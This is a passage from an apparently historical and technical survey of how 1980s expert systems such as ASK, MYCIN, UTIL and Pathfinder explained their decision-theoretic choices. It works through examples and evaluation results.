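Gruber did not regard expected utility as a rival theory of what makes a choice good. He granted that it could describe ASK's choices, and he wrote that a strategy rule could in principle use a utility function as one of its features. In his view, the practical difference was in how people build the model. A set of strategy rules is a rough model of utility built from an expert's reasons for particular choices, whereas a decision analyst puts numbers on each attribute.

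The first part of this concession needs a qualification. Suppose test A is cheap and quick, test B is cheap but slow, and test C is expensive but conclusive. One rule selects cheap, quick tests and shadows a second rule that selects cheap ones. A third, unrelated rule selects conclusive tests. Offered A and B, the program recommends only A. Offered A and C, or B and C, it recommends both tests as equals. No utility function can reproduce these choices, because if A and B each have the same utility as C, they must have the same utility as each other.

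The representation theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not apply here because it assumes that a person can compare any two options. ASK's rules do not rank A against C or judge them equal, so the user supplies the missing judgement by picking one from the list. Gruber's rules are therefore better described as an incomplete utility model than as a complete one expressed in words. This may be an advantage when a physician is using the program, because the rules leave open what the expert has not yet decided. A program working alone would need another way to choose between unranked options.

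Gruber thought rough measures were enough for most steps in a workup. Nobody had the data to estimate probabilities and utilities for every combination of actions, and an optimal choice was seldom necessary. The exception was the last decision, about an angiogram and open-heart surgery. It was a single choice with few options, and Pauker and Kassirer had analysed it successfully in 1981. ASK's rules are also least suited to this decision, because they do not look ahead and much of an angiogram's value and danger comes from the operation that may follow.

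The second part of the concession shows how a program could use both methods. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that continuing with drugs has a utility of 0.86. An angiogram has a 50% chance of revealing a blockage that surgery can treat, which would raise the utility to 0.92, but its pain and risk subtract 0.01. The expected utility of the angiogram is then 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.86 − 0.01 = 0.88. A strategy rule could select the angiogram if drugs have failed to relieve the pain and its expected utility is higher than that of more drugs.

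A physician could read the first condition directly. ASK's method of explanation would turn the second into the statement that 0.88 is more than 0.86, which is no better an explanation than the totals in the three-test example. A more useful explanation can be derived from the model behind the number, which is that on these figures the angiogram is worthwhile whenever the chance of a treatable blockage exceeds one in six.

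## Programs that explain an expected-utility choice

In the second half of the 1980s, a few researchers tried to generate explanations of expected-utility choices automatically from the underlying models. Their programs chose by a single number, and a separate process found the parts of the model that put one option ahead of another and described them in words. Edward Shortliffe, who had helped build MYCIN, took part in much of this work.

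### The reason behind a MYCIN rule

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight did not mention that the drug can permanently stain teeth that are still forming, so MYCIN could justify its advice only by quoting the rule. In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) used a decision tree to work out the justification. MYCIN could keep applying a short rule during consultations without the tree, while the people who maintained the program learned from the tree what the rule was for.

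A simplified tree with invented figures illustrates the method. The physician can give tetracycline, which cures 90% of these infections, or another antibiotic, which cures 85%. Tetracycline stains the teeth of half the children who take it, and the other drug stains none. A cure without staining has a utility of 1 and a failed treatment has a utility of 0. If a cure with stained teeth has a utility of *u*, then for a child

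EU(tetracycline) = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *u*)

EU(other drug) = 0.85

The better choice depends on the patient:

| Patient | Chance of staining | *u* | Tetracycline | Other drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with a mild infection | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.810 | 0.850 |
| Child with a dangerous infection | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.850 |
| Adult | 0 | any | 0.900 | 0.850 |

A *u* of 0.8 describes parents who would accept a 20% risk of a failed treatment to avoid stained teeth. That risk is reasonable if failure means another week of earache and a second prescription, but not if the child might die. For the mild infection, the other drug remains the better choice unless *u* is above 0.89 or the chance of staining is below 28%. For the dangerous infection, the other drug would have to cure almost as many children as tetracycline does to be the better choice.

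The age condition in MYCIN's rule therefore stands in for the chance of staining. The rule has no condition for how dangerous the infection is or whether a good substitute exists, although either could reverse the choice. An engineer who saw this could add an exception. Langlotz and colleagues used a decision-making program to produce calculations and plots for this purpose. The analysis requires somebody to say how bad stained teeth are. Whoever wrote the rule had already made that judgement but not recorded it.

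### From a tree to a paragraph

A physician at a bedside is unlikely to study plots. Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, observed that human analysts can explain decision trees in ordinary language, but computer programs had trouble doing so without mathematics. They wrote a program that compares two branches of a tree and explains in English why one has the higher expected utility.

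The program first looks for differences between the branches, such as an event that appears in only one branch or is more likely in one than in the other. It then picks the most significant differences, selects a suitable technique for explaining them, and builds a symbolic expression that justifies the choice. Finally, it turns the expression into English that contains no formulas, probabilities or utilities.

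In the tree for the child with a mild infection, only the tetracycline branch includes staining, and the chance of a cure differs between the branches. The better cure rate raises tetracycline's expected utility by 0.05, and the risk of staining lowers it by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, leaving it 0.04 below the other drug's. An explanation in this style might read: "The other antibiotic is the better choice for this child. Tetracycline is slightly more likely to cure the infection, but it may permanently stain the teeth, and for an infection this mild the staining matters more."

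Each clause of the explanation corresponds to something in the tree, and a physician can dispute any of them. But if the physician has seen staining in only a quarter of such children, tetracycline has an expected utility of 0.855 and becomes the better choice. The physician would still have no reason to object to the explanation, because "may permanently stain the teeth" is as true at 25% as at 50%. An explanation without numbers can identify the right considerations without showing that the choice depends on a doubtful estimate.

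Langlotz and colleagues concluded that such explanations "may be more persuasive and acceptable to clinicians" than those produced by decision analysis or symbolic processing alone. But persuading physicians is an odd goal if they are supposed to catch the program's mistakes.

### JESQ and its priorities

In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987), a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a program called UTIL to help users correct the model as well as understand it. He noted that Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan had kept the model's numbers and structure out of their explanations, probably because they had not been trying to help users change it. Klein and Shortliffe (1994) later presented the developed form of this approach, interpretive value analysis, in *A Framework for Explaining Decision-Theoretic Advice*.

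Klein started from JESQ, a rule-based program he had worked on at IBM. JESQ managed the queue, an area of disk storage where print jobs waited. If the queue filled up, operators had to restart the whole computer system. To free space, JESQ could, for example, have a large job copied to tape or send it to a faster printer. JESQ ran at IBM's Watson Research Center for most of a year, and the operations staff liked it.

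Each of JESQ's rules for action had a low, medium or high priority. Whoever set the priority had to consider how much space the action would free, how much work it would make for the operator, what it would cost, how it would affect the user and how quickly it would work. Klein called these considerations "bundled into a single symbol". Cohen had made much the same complaint about Hearsay-II's equation, though JESQ used readable rules. JESQ could explain how an action would free space, but not why that action was better than another. To add a rule, a programmer had to know the reasons for all the existing priorities, and programmers tended to forget those reasons.

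Klein did not think metarules were the answer. They provided a language for writing down preferences but no theory of what made one choice better than another, and they did not specify how a program should choose between its highest-level metarules. He proposed replacing the priorities with an additive score and having the program keep every part of the score.

### Splitting the difference between two options

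In Klein's main example, a printer has broken down while a user's million-line file is waiting to print. The operator has eight options. The best four are to move the file to the user's own disk until the printer is working, print it on a faster printer that uses expensive paper, print it on a slower printer with cheaper paper, and copy it to tape.

Klein scored every option from 0 to 1 on five attributes. An extra cost of up to $10, for instance, scores 1, a cost between $80 and $100 scores 0.4, and anything above $150 scores 0. He then multiplied each score by the attribute's weight to get its contribution to the total:

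| Attribute | Weight | User's disk | Expensive printer | Cheap printer | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Delay to the user | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Form of the output | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Material cost | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Time to clear the queue | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

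The other options are to delete the file, put it on punched cards, put it on microfiche or install a new printer, and none of them scores above 0.50.

Because the total is a sum, the difference between two options *a* and *b* is also a sum, with one term for each attribute:

v(*a*) − v(*b*) = Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(*a*) − Σᵢ wᵢ · vᵢ(*b*) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (vᵢ(*a*) − vᵢ(*b*))

Each term is an attribute's weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. For the user's disk and the expensive printer, the terms are 0 for the operator's time, −0.15 for delay, 0 for form, +0.12 for cost and +0.08 for clearing the queue. They add up to 0.05, the disk's lead over the printer.

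Klein states in a note that comparing the terms with one another also requires assuming that the scores measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Scores that only ranked the outcomes correctly would not show whether the saving in cost matters more than the delay.

### Choosing which reasons to give

Klein doubted that anyone wanted a list of all five differences. He had interviewed twelve operators at IBM, asking them to rank five ways of dealing with a broken printer and then explain their rankings. They mentioned only the differences between the options under discussion. When asked why waiting for the repair was better than installing a new printer, one operator laughed and said "cost!" The same operator preferred tape to waiting because tape was quick.

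UTIL's WHY command was to imitate this. If the chosen option was at least as good on every attribute, the program could report that. Otherwise, it would add up the differences in favour of the chosen option, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeded the total of the differences against it. Material cost favours the disk over the expensive printer by 0.12. This is less than the 0.15 against the disk for delay, so the program adds the 0.08 for clearing the queue. In Klein's hypothetical dialogue, UTIL's explanation is that the disk is better because of its lower material cost and shorter clearing time, and that the other option would use $100 worth of paper. When the disk is compared with the cheap printer, its advantage in clearing time is enough by itself, so the program gives only that reason.

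The resulting explanation is short and accurate, but it omits the delay to the user, which is the largest difference between the disk and the expensive printer. On Klein's figures, sparing one user a 32-minute wait is worth more than $100 of paper. The disk scores higher only because it also clears the queue 24 minutes sooner. A manager might well object to that valuation of the user's time, but would not learn of it from this explanation.

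Another command, WHY NOT, was meant to include points on both sides. If the user asks why the program did not choose punched cards, the answer is that cards would arrive slightly sooner but the disk is much better for the form of the output. The program bases "slightly" and "much" on the unweighted scores, where cards and disk get 0.6 and 0.4 for delay and 0.1 and 1 for form. A large difference on an unimportant attribute would therefore also count as "much", even if it hardly affected the choice. The user has to ask for more detail to find out how important an attribute is.

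### From an objection to a changed weight

In another of Klein's dialogues, IBM is cutting costs and a manager thinks the model gives too little weight to them. The manager displays the weights, highlights the one for material cost and presses a key labelled FIX. UTIL asks how many times more important cost has become, and the manager answers 2. The program raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.40 and divides the remaining 0.60 among the other objectives in their old proportions:

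| Objective | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction (delay and form together) | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Material cost | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Time to clear the queue | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Operator's time | 0.10 | 0.075 |

The program then recalculates every score and reports that the cheap printer and the tape now rank above the expensive printer, while the disk is still first. This solves much of the problem in the earlier example of three medical tests, where nobody could tell from a weight what changing it would do. The manager still cannot predict the effect of a change without the program, but can see it immediately and undo the change.

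The report covers only the options on the list and does not show how close the weights are to other changes in the ranking. If the program rescales the weights in the same way, the expensive printer drops to third place once the weight on cost exceeds about 0.23, and it beats the disk if the weight falls below 0.13. A sensitivity analysis would reveal both thresholds. Without one, a manager could easily think the original 0.20 left more room for error than it did.

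The word "twice" can also be misleading. Material cost and clearing time originally had equal weights. After the change, material cost counts about 2.7 times as much as clearing time, because the program doubled the weight of material cost and reduced the weight of clearing time. Klein's program displays the new weights, so an attentive manager could notice this.

Klein expected different situations to need different weights. Operators had told him that they took the quickest solution when the system was about to fail. He planned separate sets of weights for different amounts of free space, and the explanations would mention which situation the program had assumed. A hospital could do the same for urgent and stable patients. The program would use a rule to choose a set of weights, then choose an option by its score.

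### An objection that no weight can meet

Sometimes a user rejects a ranking for a reason that is not in the model. In a third dialogue, the model does not yet include the operator's time. The user adds the tape as a new option, and the program ranks it second. The user rejects this ranking without saying why.

UTIL first looks for a missing attribute rather than adjusting the weights. The weights have presumably worked for the older options, so the new option more likely differs in some respect that never mattered before. The program asks whether the tape differs from the other options in anything besides user satisfaction, cost and clearing time. The user mentions the operator's time and says that it is half as important as clearing the queue. UTIL asks how many minutes of that time the tape and the disk take, and the user answers 10 for the tape and 0.1 for the disk. It suggests assuming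 that the other options are like the disk in this respect, and the user agrees. The tape falls to fourth place.

The assumption is wrong for installing a new printer, which takes the operator three hours, but that option ranks last anyway. Klein accepted such errors in exchange for asking fewer questions, since users could correct them later. Gruber's ASK also responded to objections by asking for missing features, but each of its rules covered only the situations it described. UTIL counts the operator's time in every comparison once that time has been added as an attribute.

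Asking users whether a ranking is right and changing the model until they are satisfied is risky. Klein distinguished between using a model to find out what one ought to choose and using it to describe what one would choose anyway. He suggested that in the second case, users who already knew the best option could use the model to argue for it to others. An explanation obtained this way may follow faithfully from the weights, but somebody chose the weights to produce the conclusion, and the arithmetic would be the same if the weights had been chosen first.

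### Where the weights come from

If a user asks about material cost, UTIL can report that it accounts for 20% of the choice, but not why the figure is 20%. In one dialogue, UTIL adds that most first-shift and second-shift managers would also choose the disk, but this does not explain why they prefer it.

The 20% is also hard to judge without knowing the range of costs. In an additive model, a weight measures the importance of moving from the worst level of an attribute to the best, and Klein's scale runs from $10 or less to more than $150. If he had kept the weight of 0.20 but used a linear scale from nothing to $5,000, the price of the new printer, a saving of $100 would have contributed 0.004 instead of 0.12, and the expensive printer would have scored higher than the disk. A user who is told only the percentage may therefore approve a weight without realising what it implies. A direct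 comparison, such as $100 of paper against half an hour of a user's time, would be easier to dispute.

People may also disagree about such comparisons for good reasons. When Klein gave several operators the same situation, they did not all rank the actions the same way. He inferred that some rankings must have been worse than others, because one had to be the best. That follows only if the operators had the same aims. An operator who puts the users' time first and one who puts the budget first may both rank the options correctly by their own weights. A decomposed score can show them where they differ, but someone at the installation still has to decide whose weights the program should use.

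### Interactions and uncertain outcomes

The exact split also depends on the additive formula. In Klein's model, getting the output quickly is worth the same whatever form it takes, so punched cards earn credit for speed even if the user has no way of reading them. Suppose instead that user satisfaction is the delay score multiplied by the form score. The disk then gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and the cards get 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, a difference of 0.34. How much of this comes from form depends on which attribute one changes first in going from the cards to the disk:

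| Order of the changes | Effect of better form | Effect of longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| Form first, then delay | +0.54 | −0.20 |
| Delay first, then form | +0.36 | −0.02 |

Both rows add up to 0.34, but the delay is ten times as important in the first as in the second. Speed is worth little while the output is on cards and much more once the user can read it. A program could average the two orders, which gives +0.45 and −0.11. In game theory, these averages are called Shapley values. They also add up to 0.34, but −0.11 is not the effect of the delay in either case. It would be clearer to tell the user that speed matters only if the output is readable, which is a statement about two attributes together.

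The formula can also affect the choice. If satisfaction is calculated as a product and keeps its weight of 0.50, the disk's total falls to 0.70 while the expensive printer stays at 0.80 and is chosen. Klein based his assumption that the attributes were independent on conversations with operators. He acknowledged that UTIL did not guarantee that attributes users added later would also be independent, though the program could ask some standard questions to check.

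The tetracycline tree has a mild interaction of the same kind. A failed treatment has a utility of 0 whether or not the teeth are stained, so staining matters only for children who are cured. Staining lowers expected utility by 0.09 at tetracycline's cure rate and by 0.085 at the other drug's. The difference is too small to affect an explanation in words, but a program that printed a single figure for staining would have to use one or the other.

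Uncertainty is less of an obstacle. Klein treated outcomes as certain, because he thought probabilities were not worth the trouble in managing print jobs. Strictly speaking, then, his totals are values and not expected utilities. If the scores also represent people's preferences between gambles, the same split works for expected utility:

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (E[vᵢ(*a*)] − E[vᵢ(*b*)])

where E[vᵢ(*a*)] is the score of *a* on attribute *i*, averaged over the possible outcomes. Klein assumed that the printer would be repaired in about 30 minutes. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the repair will take more than an hour, in which case the disk scores 0 for delay. The disk's total becomes 0.85 − 0.10*p*, and the expensive printer is the better choice if *p* is above 0.5. The program could still attribute the change entirely to delay, and the operator, who may have just spoken to the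 repair engineer, could correct the probability.

Medical decisions often involve both complications, because the values of tests and treatments depend on one another. Langlotz and colleagues compared the branches of a decision tree, which preserves those dependencies. Klein's method gives a tidier list of reasons, but it works only on a model that already separates into independent parts.

### Measuring what an explanation is worth

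Klein planned to evaluate UTIL informally, by showing it to colleagues, his thesis committee and the operators at IBM, and to leave any formal evaluation until after he graduated. His interviews are evidence of how operators explain their own choices, but they do not show that operators given explanations of this kind would find the faults in a model.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) suggests that such a test should measure how much an explanation can improve performance on a particular decision. The paper applies decision theory to explanations, treating each one as a piece of information and valuing it by that improvement. This resembles calculating the value of information from a medical test, except that the evidence is about the program's reasoning rather than the patient.

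Guo and colleagues distinguish the largest improvement anyone could achieve with an explanation, the part of that improvement that people do not already achieve without it, and the explanation's effect on what people actually do. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 recommendations from a program like UTIL are wrong because a cost entry is out of date. Operators who see only the recommendation catch 2 of these errors from their own knowledge, so they make 92 correct choices. An ideal reader of the separate contributions would catch all 10, so the explanation could add at most 8 correct choices. If operators who see the contributions make 95 correct choices, the explanation has improved their results by 3.

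The same calculation shows that a convincing explanation is not necessarily useful. If a fluent paragraph persuaded the operators to accept all 100 recommendations, they would trust the program more but make only 90 correct choices, 2 fewer than without any explanation. Researchers who judged the paragraph by asking the operators whether it was convincing would count it as a success.

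## Pathfinder: giving up some efficiency for an explainable order of questions

Langlotz and Klein kept the calculated choice and explained it afterwards. The builders of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, instead changed how it chose questions, because pathologists found the calculated order confusing. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Lawrence Fagan of Stanford began the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. Pathfinder came to rely on probabilities and utilities throughout, so it is also a good test of Cohen's claim that decision analysis demands too much modelling.

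### Diagnosis under the microscope

A pathologist examines a slice of a lymph node and tells the treating physicians which disease the patient has. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphomas in which specialists changed up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. Pathfinder was meant to bring general pathologists' diagnoses closer to those of specialists. It covered more than 60 diseases, 25 of them benign, and more than 130 features, most of them visible through a microscope.

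The first version used logical rules and ignored uncertainty. Because it went through its rules in a fixed order, it frustrated Nathwani by asking questions that could not separate the diseases still under consideration. The next version combined evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. Nathwani's colleagues then switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After several cases, he exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved significantly.

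In one session with a later version, the pathologist reports that follicles, round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90% of the slice, lie back to back and show a marked polarity. The program lists the possible diseases with their probabilities. When the pathologist asks what to look for next, the program recommends checking for monocytoid cells, another kind of immune cell. These are prominent, which leaves early AIDS as the only possibility. The pathologist can also ignore the recommendations and report any other feature.

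### The most informative question

Early versions of Pathfinder compared diseases one by one and chose questions by entropy, as the kidney program had done in its first phase. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that users found this behaviour confusing or counterintuitive. Pathologists tended to think about groups of similar diseases and preferred to work through the parts of a problem in a particular order.

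An example with invented features shows how the two can differ. Four diseases are equally likely: Hodgkin's disease, which is malignant, and three benign infections. Each feature is either always or never present in a given disease.

| Feature | Hodgkin's disease | Cat-scratch disease | Syphilis | Mononucleosis | Expected reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | 1 bit |
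| B | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0.81 bits |
| C | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | 0.81 bits |

The program asks about feature A first because A divides the possibilities in half. It then asks about feature B if A is present or feature C if A is absent, and the answer settles the diagnosis. No other order needs fewer questions on average.

But the first question separates Hodgkin's disease and cat-scratch disease from syphilis and mononucleosis. Hodgkin's disease is treated with radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and cat-scratch disease with antibiotics. No pathologist would have a name for that pair or a reason to consider them together. The program could correctly report that A reduces the entropy by a full bit, but this would not help a pathologist who wanted to know what the question was for.

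### Questions about groups of diseases

In *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation* (1986), Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues proposed simplifying this strategy so that the program could justify its questions more easily. Pathologists had described how they divided a diagnosis into a series of smaller tasks, each more detailed than the last. Using a hierarchy of disease groups, Pathfinder could do the same, first deciding between broad groups and then between the smaller groups or single diseases within them.

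In the example, the program first has to distinguish malignant from benign disease, so it asks about B. If B is absent, it next has to distinguish the viral infection, mononucleosis, from the two bacterial ones, so it asks about C. It asks about A only if it still has to distinguish cat-scratch disease from syphilis. It can explain each question by naming the groups that the question helps separate, and a pathologist can object that a different distinction is more urgent.

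The diagnosis now takes one question for Hodgkin's disease, two for mononucleosis and three for each of the others. The average is 2.25, so the explainable order adds an average of one question for every four cases. An unbalanced hierarchy can add more. With eight equally likely diseases, a program that tested for one at a time would need about 4.4 questions on average, compared with three if it could always halve the list.

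Looking for another feature on a slide already under the microscope takes very little effort, so pathologists could easily answer some extra questions. The same hierarchy would be harder to justify in the chest-pain case, where an extra step might be an angiogram.

The groups also gave users some control. Pathologists divided the diseases in different ways, and the 1989 version let the user choose a grouping during a case. In *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System*, Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues describe how the program combined its calculations with "strategic scripts" that physicians already knew. A pathologist who chose another grouping could predict what the next questions would be about. Predicting this after changing a few probabilities would be much harder. The program still used a score to choose among the features that separated the groups.

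Pathfinder could graph how each possible finding for a single feature would change the relative probability of the two leading diseases. In the session above, these were early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of follicles. The graph showed that absent monocytoid cells would slightly favour hyperplasia, while present or prominent ones would strongly favour AIDS. It also showed that the cost of checking for these cells was negligible.

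A pathologist can read such a graph quickly, but the program's score depended on all the diseases. If Hodgkin's disease and cat-scratch disease led the list in the four-disease example, the graph for feature A would show no change, even though asking about A was the most informative. Grouping the diseases brings the explanation closer to the calculation, because the explanation names the same groups that the program compares.

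### Putting a value on a wrong diagnosis

Entropy treats every disease as equally serious and every question as equally expensive. Heckerman and colleagues considered this assumption highly inaccurate for lymph-node diseases. If a pathologist mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks, but if the pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, the patient's chance of a cure may fall from 90% to less than 20% before anyone discovers the error.

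The team therefore gave Pathfinder a utility for every combination of actual disease and diagnosis, and replaced entropy with value of information. The program subtracted the cost of observing each feature from that feature's value of information, then recommended the feature with the highest result, or none if no result was above zero.

This changes the order of questions in the four-disease example. Suppose a diagnosis has a utility of 1 if it correctly distinguishes malignant from benign disease and 0 otherwise. Without further evidence, the best diagnosis is benign, which is right three times in four and so has an expected utility of 0.75. Observing feature B raises this to 1, so the observation is worth 0.25. Observing feature A by itself is worth nothing. If A is absent, the disease is certainly benign, but if it is present, benign and malignant are equally likely, and the average stays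 at 0.75. The program now starts with the question a pathologist would ask. Some of the strangeness in the original order therefore came from choosing questions by entropy, and a better measure would have removed it.

Nathwani supplied the utilities. The team thought the utilities should represent a patient's preferences, so he imagined having each disease himself, to set aside his interest in research, his professional pride and his fear of lawsuits. For a serious error, his colleagues asked him to imagine a pill that would kill him painlessly with probability *p* and otherwise cure him, and to name the *p* at which he would be indifferent between taking it and not taking it. For a minor error, they asked how much he would pay to avoid the consequences.

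They put both kinds of answer on one scale using the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which Nathwani valued at $20. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that treatment was as bad as 5 micromorts. The conversion works only for small risks. If it also worked for large ones, someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 should also accept certain death for $10 million.

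Sixty diseases make 3,600 pairs, each needing a utility. Nathwani reduced this to 1,296 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook into 36 classes. The team then built most of the utilities from separate judgements, such as the harm of delaying a treatment or of giving it to somebody who doesn't need it. This avoided more than 80% of the direct assessments, but the work still took about 60 hours. It also left a record of the judgements behind those utilities. The kidney program had no such record for the penalty it attached to a biopsy.

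Other patients might give very different answers. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 90% chance of mononucleosis, and that missing Hodgkin's disease reduces the chance of survival by 70 percentage points. Treating for Hodgkin's disease lowers the risk of death by an average of 7 percentage points. It is worthwhile if the patient considers needless chemotherapy and radiotherapy less bad than a risk of death just under 8%. The treatment is likely to cause sterility, so a patient who wants children may well disagree with one who doesn't.

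For this reason, the team did not allow Pathfinder to recommend a diagnosis. It reported probabilities and suggested what to look for, and left the rest to the patient and the physicians. In an informal study, Heckerman and colleagues found that the suggestions depended much less on the utilities, and were often similar to those of a version that simply scored malignant disease as 1 and benign disease as 0. To the extent that this holds, a pathologist can predict much of the program's behaviour by knowing that it first looks for whatever would best show whether the disease is malignant.

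### Two versions on 53 cases

*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program that used the same utilities. Pathfinder 1 assumed that one feature provides no information about another once the disease is known, while Pathfinder 2 represented the connections between features.

The 53 cases came in sequence from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so they were probably harder than average. A community pathologist who had recently trained with him entered the features she saw. Nathwani then looked only at her list and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. The reference diagnosis was the one with the highest expected utility under his probabilities.

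Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the patient's true disease as the reference, because the community pathologist sometimes missed or misread features. In an earlier study, such errors had completely hidden the difference between the two versions.

They measured accuracy in two ways. Nathwani rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. They also calculated the loss, which is the expected utility of the reference diagnosis minus that of the program's diagnosis, using Nathwani's probabilities for both. A program that reaches the reference diagnosis has no loss, even if its probabilities differ somewhat from Nathwani's.

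| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Agreement with the reference diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Hours to build, without the utilities | 48 | 85 |

The ratings show that Pathfinder 2 was better, but we need the losses to judge whether the improvement was worth the extra work. At $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 per case. Building Pathfinder 2 took the team about 40 more hours, which cost $16,000 at a combined rate of $400 an hour, so the work paid for itself after three cases.

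However, the $6,000 figure depends heavily on a few cases. Pathfinder 1 had a loss in only six cases, and the standard deviation of 1,684 micromorts implies that one of them accounted for at least 47% of the total loss. A permutation test found that if the versions were equally good, there would be an 8% chance of a more extreme difference in losses and a 0.7% chance of a more extreme difference in ratings. Still, even half the improvement would have repaid the extra work within six cases.

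Heckerman and Nathwani also concluded that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as Nathwani, which is harder to accept because Nathwani had supplied both the program's probabilities and utilities and the reference it was judged against. His loss was therefore zero by definition. The program's loss was small enough that chance could explain it, but with 53 cases the study could also have missed a real difference. The study shows that the program could reproduce one expert's judgement very closely on difficult cases. It tested the diagnoses, not the order of the questions or whether pathologists understood the explanations.

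### The objection that the model must be complete

Cohen objected that decision analysis needs "a complete, combinatorial model of each decision", including the joint probabilities of all possible results of earlier tests. For Pathfinder, a full analysis would have to compare every strategy of the form "look for this feature, then that one if it is present". With 100 features, there are more than 10³⁰ such strategies.

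Pathfinder avoided this by looking one step ahead. It valued each feature as if the pathologist would make a diagnosis immediately after observing it, then repeated the calculation once the answer was known. That takes 100 calculations per step instead of 10³⁰. The method can miss two observations that are useful only together, as in the earlier example of two tests. Heckerman and colleagues thought this seldom mattered in practice. Gorry and Octo Barnett had found in 1968 that the shortcut hardly reduced the accuracy of a program for congenital heart disease, and Pathfinder's questions almost always impressed Nathwani. Neither finding is strong evidence that the shortcut works when the first test is expensive and becomes useful only after the second.

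Looking one step ahead still requires probabilities for combinations of findings. If 100 features can each be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for every disease. Pathfinder 1 needed only one probability per feature and disease, because it treated the features as independent. They sometimes weren't. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles make damage to the neighbouring channels, called sinuses, much more likely. Suppose each finding by itself multiplies the odds of a disease by 4. Starting from even odds, a program that counts the two findings separately reaches a probability of 94%. If the second finding follows automatically from the first, the correct probability is 80%.

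Pathfinder 2 used a belief network, a diagram in which arrows connect only the features that affect one another. Features with no arrow between them are treated as independent, so nobody has to supply probabilities for their combinations. Nathwani had to assess 13,736 of the network's 74,854 probabilities, and the software calculated the rest.

Because he could not draw the whole network at once, he drew small ones for pairs of diseases that pathologists often confuse, and a program joined them together. He needed to consider only three features, for instance, to distinguish two forms of Hodgkin's disease. Comparing a few similar diseases at a time made the model easier to build and the questions easier to explain.

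The network also improved Nathwani's estimates. Pathfinder 2's rating was clearly better in 12 cases. The connections between features contributed in eight of these, including five where the benefit was indirect. For example, Nathwani could estimate the colour of certain large cells more accurately once he could say which kind of cell he meant.

Heckerman and colleagues applied a version of Cohen's complaint to MYCIN's certainty factors. A rule might say that peritonitis, inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, is evidence of appendicitis with a strength of 0.7. But if a patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy may have caused the peritonitis. The bleeding makes peritonitis more likely and appendicitis less likely, but the rule can only raise belief in both. The 0.7 summarises a relationship between several causes without identifying them. A belief network keeps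 the causes separate, so it can lower the probability of appendicitis when another explanation appears.

Belief networks also have limits. The assumption that each patient had only one disease worked for Pathfinder because different diseases usually affect different lymph nodes or different parts of a node. It doesn't work for a program for internal medicine, where a patient may have several diseases at once. With 600 diseases that may occur together, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible diagnoses, and each would need a utility for every possible mistake.

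Changing a network can also have consequences that its builders miss. Nathwani had not estimated how some features would look in circumstances he considered impossible. When he later decided that one could occur and raised its probability above 0, he also had to supply the missing estimates. The team made several errors of this kind, and one caused Pathfinder 2 to do worse than Pathfinder 1 in one of the 53 cases.

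### A model for the case at hand

Pathfinder became a commercial product called Intellipath in 1988, and by 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) cites Pathfinder as an example of a fixed model that users adapt by entering the details of a case. Such a model works only when the same kind of decision comes up again and again, with the same options and the same relevant considerations.

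Their example is an airliner with smoke coming from an engine. The airline can replace the engine immediately, which is expensive, or try to repair it on the plane, which may cause a delay. The chance of meeting the schedule depends on the fault, the time until departure, the spare parts at the airport and how busy the mechanics are. An analyst advising on one flight can include all these factors in a single probability, but a program that advises on every flight would need a model covering every combination of them.

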